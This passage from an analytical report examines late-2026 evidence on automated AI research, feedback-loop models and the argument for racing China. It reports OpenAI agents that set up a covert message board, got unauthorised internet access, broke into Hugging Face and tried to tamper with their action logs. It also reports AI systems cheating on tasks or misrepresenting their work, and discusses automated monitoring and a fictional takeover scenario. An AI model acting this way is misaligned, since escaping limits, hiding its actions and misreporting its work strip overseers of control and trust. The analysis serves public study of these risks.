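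Sacks allowed that the situation "could change". In 2026 Verdon complained that only Anthropic had a Mythos-class model, and thought that a recent dispute between the company and the government would not have arisen if OpenAI and xAI had also had one. Sacks had been glad to see no such gap, but this one doesn't refute him, because companies that keep overtaking one another will each have a lead for a time.

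Sacks has since turned to the critics. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported in November that Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In January, according to Fortune (2026), he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race. Neither claim, even if true, would make a rapid takeoff less likely.

### Landians without a foom

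Land's admirers can give up on a sudden takeoff and keep most of his theory, since he thinks the runaway began around 1500. One of them, who used to worry about AI risk, wrote in an online discussion that it had become increasingly hard to defend either a foom within our lifetimes or a single dominant machine with one unchangeable goal. This admirer still ranked intelligence above any species, doubted that interrupting its growth would benefit anyone, and feared boring futures most. This is only one person's change of mind, but it fits Land's theory, which works better with many competitors and plenty of time.

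Verdon calls himself a Landian, but he has moved away from Land on whether anyone can steer capitalism. He told Manifold that he used to want no central control and now thinks some is needed, as long as it is simple. He argues that little information reaches the top of a large system, so the top should exert little detailed control. His model is the American central bank, which makes one choice and leaves the rest to companies.

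### Slow enough for markets, fast enough for the stars

If AI improves gradually in many places, the case for emergency restraint is weaker, because people can learn from failures and no laboratory can take over the world in a week. Verdon's trust in markets depends on this. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and that customers would therefore choose reliable systems. He compared the result to the domestication of wolves into dogs. But domestication took many generations, during which people remained in charge, and liability deters a company only if someone can still sue it after an accident.

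But the gains Verdon promises would take centuries without a powerful feedback loop of some kind. He wants civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. At its first stage, people would use as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight, roughly nine thousand times what they use now, or about thirteen doublings. This would take about three hundred years if energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, but thirteen years if it doubled every year, in line with the faster of the growth rates that Besiroglu and Erdil expect.

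Growth that fast would be hard to control even if no machine redesigned itself. Even a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, can include an economy that doubles in a single year, provided that slower doublings come first. Governments do have more ways to control a production loop, because they can see power stations and factories being built and refuse to license them, while a software loop could run inside existing data centres. But the physicist interviewed by Forethought argues that competition makes it hard to hold back, an objection Vinge raised earlier to banning AI.

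In 2026 Verdon said some regulation of AI might be appropriate, but he thought it best to have none until people understood how the technology works. But until they do, nobody can rule out the fast takeoff he doubts, and rules written after one began would probably come too late.

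## How far has AI research been automated by late 2026?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. According to these figures, the share is rising very quickly. For Good's intelligence explosion to have started, this automation would also have to speed up progress, and the speed-up would have to continue without an ever-growing supply of people and chips.

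A laboratory could automate all its coding and go no faster if experiments, rather than code, were the bottleneck. It could also speed up once and then continue at a new steady pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, draws the same distinction and adds that improving one component of an AI system doesn't necessarily make the system better at research.

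### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's June report, *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

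Staff gave a lower figure when Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic also tests its models on small pieces of research. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic isn't training its real models 52 times faster. But the comparison with people is fair, and Claude is now far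 ahead of them on a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents more freedom to investigate whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

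Models' ability to choose the next research step is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Nobody has published how often each kind of moment occurs, but if they were equally common, a model that scored 64 per cent on the first kind and 20 per cent on the second would beat the researcher about 42 per cent of the time.

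### The 26 per cent

In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

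The jump from 1 to 26 may exaggerate the change in Claude. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have been enough to move them all up to it. Conversely, the score of zero at level 5 may hide a lot of progress.

Anthropic's method also leaves room for doubt, because Claude both gathered the evidence about its own work and graded it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including staff messages, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude assigned the levels. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to check key measurements.

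### OpenAI's research intern

According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, the same weekend its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

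By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours of agent running time, for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Because an agent-workday is just eight hours of running time, one agent running day and night for each researcher would almost produce that figure, even if it did nothing useful.

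OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Agents succeeded more often between January and July at most levels of difficulty, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Some of the best evidence is indirect. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels, and several teams that held advice sessions for researchers have seen attendance fall. One of those teams has ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

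### What outsiders can check

Almost all of these numbers come from companies that sell the systems they are measuring. Anthropic's February risk report based its case about automated research partly on a survey of model use. METR (2026) reviewed that case and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and thought the survey provided little evidence either way about the overall risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before it is fully automated.

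This objection also applies to Anthropic's narrow definition of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic has not reached that point, but a feedback loop could become strong while people still take part in it.

Evidence from outside the companies is thinner and more mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. Chan, Winter and colleagues also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what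 they have done. Laboratories therefore have to spend some of the time they save on checking the systems' work.

### Has progress sped up because of it?

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, is the closest thing to an outside measure of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic reports that the horizon now doubles about every four months, down from seven, and Chan and colleagues estimate that it has recently doubled about every three.

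But Chan and colleagues date the faster trend from 2024. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code until February 2025, so AI coding can't explain why the trend changed when it did. It might explain a further acceleration since then, but Anthropic's own examples don't show one. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks a year after that. Task length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, though three models are too few to show that progress slowed.

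METR then found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. In the same year, Claude's share of the leading role rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

A more direct measure would be how fast software efficiency improves, since that is what AI researchers work on. The computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly two and a half times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight others, lists estimates of yearly improvement ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The highest is one of the newest, but this doesn't show that progress has accelerated, because it counts improvements at every stage of development, while the lowest covers only the main training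 of small models. Outsiders also have poor information about how much computing went into models released since 2024.

Even a clear acceleration would be hard to attribute to AI. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. That number rose along with their use of coding agents, but OpenAI's supply of computing also grew a great deal over the same period. OpenAI says the overall pace of progress probably won't match its measures of activity, because some steps in research are harder to speed up. Code review is already one such step at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

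Deliberate pauses can slow a laboratory's model releases even as its research gets faster. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks in the summer. It did so after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Would the rise sustain itself?

Cunningham's group asked whether AI is already useful enough to keep research accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. In the loop they study, better software lets a company train a more capable model on the same computers, and that model adds to the research effort, which produces better software. If a 10 per cent improvement in software leads, after one pass through the loop, to another of more than 10 per cent, the process accelerates by itself, as the reaction in Fermi's pile grew once each neutron produced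 more than one new neutron.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score, and estimate that a 10 per cent gain in software efficiency corresponds to about two-thirds of a point. They take the returns to research, r, to be about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the loop to sustain itself, two-thirds of a point must therefore bring 10 per cent more research effort, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so under this model the loop would have sustained itself if switching to the newer version had made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

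Cunningham's group then compared this threshold with reported gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI gave engineers any advantage. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is correct, productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. A rise of 15 per cent per point would have required about a tenfold gain. The group concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

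The 9 per cent average is probably too high, because the staff probably overestimated and because engineers' time is only one input to research. But the figure may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the sixteen points, the figure for those eight would be about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold.

The threshold itself moves a lot with the growth rates. The first row below is the calculation by Cunningham's group, and the other rows put different rates into the same formula:

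| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | 32% |

The second row uses the highest published estimate of software progress, and on that assumption the loop might already sustain itself. The third row is also possible. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. The calculation helps organise the question, but it can't yet answer it reliably.

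Most of the missing numbers are available only to the companies. Cunningham's group found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. They suggest that a laboratory could give its teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results. If that is too expensive, it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both.

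### A spurt or an explosion?

A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham's group imagine that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and that AI can improve only one. The total could then never fall below half its original level, so progress would look like a runaway for a while and then stall. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up is the kind of result that could produce such a spurt, because it came from a task a computer can score automatically. Cunningham's group think AI will probably help most with work of this sort, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

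The acceleration might also be confined to certain abilities. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, programming and improving algorithms while making only ordinary progress at work that is slow or difficult to check. Cunningham's group consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, although a discovery such as a method that learns from very few examples could spread the gains to other abilities.

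In another feedback loop, better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to make better models. Cunningham's group consider it obvious that this is already happening inside AI companies. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone, but companies still depend heavily on investors and have to wait for factories and power stations to be built.

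### The case that it is close

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They agree that the gains "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's group for this claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

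Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for a speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham's group reserves the phrase for abilities that become infinite in a finite time. The first definition is more useful, since nothing physical becomes infinite.

Their forecast begins with the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test, models generated about half a million tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives between 2 million and 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also doesn't account for whether enough computers would be left for the researchers' experiments.

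They then estimate how fast the loop would run after full automation, using averages from Ho and Whitfill's study of three fields. Software efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. If each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

The average value for λ, the allowance for duplicated work, is oddly high at 1.40, since the standard model keeps it at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The forecast is still dramatic, but it assumes that computing and data don't run short. Chan and colleagues also share Eth and Davidson's doubts about how far past estimates of r apply to a fixed stock of chips.

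They add a shortage of data to the obstacles discussed in earlier studies. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research has the same advantage because agents can test a change quickly. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive.

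### Watching the agents

Automating research also reduces how much of it people understand. At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. People therefore see very little of the work directly, and the quality of the monitoring depends on the automated systems that do it.

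Chan and colleagues cite the attack on Hugging Face as an example of what can go wrong. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Omohundro predicted similar behaviour from his chess robot. The agents were doing tests, not designing their successors, but Chan and colleagues fear that agents employed on AI research could corrupt the training of later models in ways that people would no longer have the expertise to notice.

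### Forecasts

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate METR's trend to predict that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take people months. The date depends on the doubling rate. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months from Opus 4.6's twelve hours in early 2026, it reaches about nine months of human work by July 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it reaches about five weeks. In either case, the model would succeed at only half of tasks of that length.

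Other forecasters disagree widely. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple its pace by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These are different events, and an AI that could build its successor might not do it faster than people.

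The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If the forecast is right, Cunningham's calculation should soon show each new model raising research productivity by considerably more per point than the 9 per cent that his group derived from the Anthropic staff's estimate. Outsiders could check this only if the companies published enough information.

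## How did the intelligence explosion become an argument for racing?

Anyone who expects AI to start improving itself soon has a reason to care which country gets there first. Since 2024 several writers and officials have argued on these grounds that the United States must beat China to superintelligence. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI systems will soon be able to do AI research, and their improvements will feed on one another.
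2. Whoever starts this loop first will gain a lead that keeps growing.
3. Rivals will not stop.
4. So one's own side must start it first.

The conclusion also follows only if whoever starts the loop can control what it produces, a premise advocates sometimes leave out. Good and Vinge both thought rivalry would keep anyone from holding back. They meant this as a prediction, but advocates of racing treat it as advice, and by 1998 Good suspected the rivalry would end in extinction.

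People can also favour a race without believing in an explosion. A government may want better AI, as it wants better aircraft, to compete with other governments. On that view, a country that falls behind can catch up later. The prospect of an explosion makes falling behind look permanent, which seems to justify much larger risks.

### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published that June. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control machines more capable than people. OpenAI had fired him in April after he raised security concerns, according to course notes from Aalborg University.

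He supported the first premise by extending trends. By his figures, given in an abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), the computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms had each been growing about threefold a year. Developers had also learned to turn chatbots into agents. In four years, these advances had taken models from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever secondary-school pupil. He argued that another jump of the same size would by 2027 produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that could do an AI researcher's job.

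After that, Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2* explains that the machines would need to automate only AI research, not the whole economy, and that within a few years there might be enough computers to run 100 million of them. He thought they could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence will give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage". He illustrated this with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with more modern weapons defeated a large army and suffered few losses. He thought China could still compete, partly by stealing American secrets. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese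 Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast is hard to check because a successful theft may leave no public trace.

Aschenbrenner called the problem of control unsolved but solvable, and warned that things could easily "go off the rails during a rapid intelligence explosion". He argued that a large lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead can spend six months checking its systems and still be first, which a country two months ahead can't do. This is the best part of his case, because it treats the lead as a means to safety instead of a prize. But it works only if the leader then slows down, and the people deciding when to slow down will be the ones who built the lead by hurrying.

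### Does a lead grow?

The second premise is a claim about growth, so the simple growth model can test it. Suppose two laboratories run the same loop, with β set to 1 and a first doubling that takes a month, but one starts a month earlier. When the second laboratory begins, the first has software twice as good. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, its software is eight times as good as its rival's if r, the returns to research, is 1.2, still twice as good if r is 1, and only about 1.2 times as good if r is 0.8.

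So the lead grows only if r is above 1, and most published ranges for r include values above and below 1. The calculation also assumes that the second laboratory learns nothing from the first. Hanson thought that leaks and imitation had kept the leaders of earlier economic revolutions from dominating the world, and recent AI development gives his view some support. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects, at lower cost.

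The argument for racing also requires that better software give a country power over others. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks what a country is supposed to lead in, since one might have the best model while another has more robots, factories and trained engineers. He would count an advantage as serious if, for example, one side could attack the other's weapons systems with software that the victim could neither detect nor counter. Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as enough to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). Most advocates of racing avoid the phrase, but they must assume that the winner gains something close to it if they argue that losing would be irreversible.

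### From an alliance of democracies to a race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more cautious case in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He wanted democracies to form an "entente" that would secure its own supply of chips, deny chips to adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority", then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He also rejected the idea that a self-improving machine would transform the world within days, because experiments, factories and laws take time. His 2024 case for a democratic lead was therefore mainly about ordinary military and economic competition.

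The intelligence explosion entered the argument in January 2025, with Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that American limits on chip exports now mattered even more, although DeepSeek's success had led some people to conclude that they were failing. He expected AI better than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He added that this temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. This is the second premise of the argument for racing, though he offered it as a possibility.

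His conclusion depends on what limits research. If a shortage of computing holds back automated researchers, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, then denying chips to a rival slows its research too. If better software can sustain the loop on existing machines, a rival needs far fewer chips to join in. The case for export controls is therefore weakest where a software explosion is most likely. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) raises another difficulty. Scarcity may be pushing Chinese engineers to use computing more efficiently, and a self-improvement loop also needs more efficient software.

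In Washington, the argument for racing no longer depended on an intelligence explosion. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and priority for their supplies. The recommendation defined AGI as AI that matches people at every mental task and didn't mention self-improvement.

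President Trump took office two months later and ordered his officials to remove barriers to American "dominance" in AI. His administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for faster construction of data centres, fewer regulations and exports of American technology to allies. It argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks, one of the officials who signed it, wrote the following month that the predicted rapid takeoff hadn't happened. He still wanted the United States to win the race, though he didn't think anyone was about to gain a permanent lead.

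Others have since mixed the two arguments. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, treats AI as part of the industrial base on which national power rests. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) mentions AI's improvements to its own code only in a list of expected gains, alongside logistics and manufacturing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University's site, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI but concedes that the winner would still face existential risks. This undermines the fourth step, because going first does not protect against those risks.

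### Sabotage and lost control

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, accepted that automated research might bring a decade of progress in a year, but concluded that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a mistake. They argued that if the United States seemed about to succeed, China would face either a rival with overwhelming power or a superintelligence that nobody controlled. Either would threaten China's survival, so it would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

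*Superintelligence Strategy* predicted that great powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. A state could begin with spying, then corrupt a training run with a cyberattack, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. The paper also proposed keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips in the United States so that a war over Taiwan would do less damage.

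This answers the third premise without needing trust, since a rival that won't stop voluntarily may stop when someone threatens its machines. But a state can deter only what it can see and reach, and a software loop inside existing data centres might advance a long way before another government was sure of it. Threats of sabotage therefore work best if the takeoff is gradual, and even then they risk war. A large American lead could make China think it had little time left to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

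The scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025) shows how a race could go wrong even for the winner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, wrote it with Scott Alexander and three others. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI agents to speed up its research, and China steals one of its models. By the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain is about two months ahead of the Chinese project. Its automated researchers make a year's progress in algorithms every week, and its staff find signs that the newest system is working against them.

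At that speed, two months are worth more than eight years of progress, which is why the company's leaders are reluctant to stop. In one ending they carry on, and the machines eventually exterminate humanity. In the other they slow down, replace the system with one they can understand, and survive. A story can't show how likely either ending is, and its dates depend on guesses about how much automation speeds up research. But it does show a conflict in the race argument, because a faster explosion makes a short lead more valuable while leaving the leader less time to find out whether the system is safe.

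### Will rivals stop?

Whether a rival would stop depends on what it thinks it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a country values winning outright at 100, losing to its rival at 0 and an agreement not to race at 50. If one side races, there is a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of AI altogether. If both race, they cut corners and the chance is 30 per cent, but otherwise each is equally likely to win. The country's average results, with invented numbers chosen only to show the reasoning, are:

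| What the two sides do | If losing control costs 100 | If losing control costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 5 | −265 |
| The country pauses, its rival races | −10 | −100 |
| The country races, its rival pauses | 80 | −10 |
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 5 when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies. In the second column, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The columns differ only in how bad both sides think a loss of control would be.

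A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models this more fully, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, by also including the gap between the two sides and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In the last case, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard, but a shortage of chips does not. The third premise is therefore partly within people's control, because evidence about danger can change a rival's choice. Exaggerating the prize pushes that choice toward racing. In September 2026 Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter".

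### The same premise, a slower pace

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By the summer, people inside the laboratories were citing the prospect of self-improvement as a reason to slow down.

In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government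 to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI development, so that people would have the option later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Some signatories went further in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Jason Wolfe noted that many experts considered an explosion plausible within two years. These claims are the first and third premises of the race argument, but both concluded that the racers must coordinate. Wolfe wanted agreements that each side could check, since neither could otherwise tell whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

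Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which makes it hard to dismiss as the work of a few dissidents. But a count that Mowshowitz reprints found that only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

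Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He objected to its promises of better "security measures" and oversight, which he thought would be useless against a machine that was already improving itself. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but defended the letter's vagueness because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

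The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Amodei cited the attack as one of two reasons for changing his mind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The public evidence for this acceleration was thinner than he suggested. His other reason, which doesn't depend on speed, was that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

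Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Testing the weak models of that period for deception was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Researchers could learn what goes wrong from the models of 2026, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This reasoning fits his proposal to slow down now rather than earlier, but it leaves open whether lessons from today's models would apply to much stronger ones.

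He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work in their offices with access similar to employees', which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Amodei kept one part of the race argument. In a passage Bauschard discusses, he held that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore asked for tighter chip controls, better protection against theft and, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. Aschenbrenner had also proposed using a lead to make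 time for safety work, but Amodei's version does not require the United States to go faster, since slowing China can also lengthen the lead. But if China sees the United States using the extra time to secure its advantage, it has less reason to join the third step.

Bauschard also finds it inconsistent that Amodei feared AI would escape human control but, when writing about China, assumed it would obey the Chinese government and help it dominate democracies. Either is possible, but they lead to different policies. America has reason to fear losing the race if Chinese systems would obey, but if nobody's systems would, China has as much reason as America to stop the race.

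### Washington and Beijing

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's essay within two days. Within three days, Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Sacks, by then out of government, had already accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would keep smaller companies out. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him comparing a proposed regulator to the queue at a driving-licence office and predicting that "China's gonna win if we do this".

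Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, but that doesn't settle whether the rules are good. Sacks's own argument is about ordinary competition. He grants that a superintelligence beyond human control is a legitimate worry, but thinks companies have exaggerated it far beyond the evidence.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it. It sets no limit on how fast companies may automate their research.

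The agreement with China is also modest. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The name makes the dialogue sound more dramatic than it is, because Trump and his officials call all AI superintelligence. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

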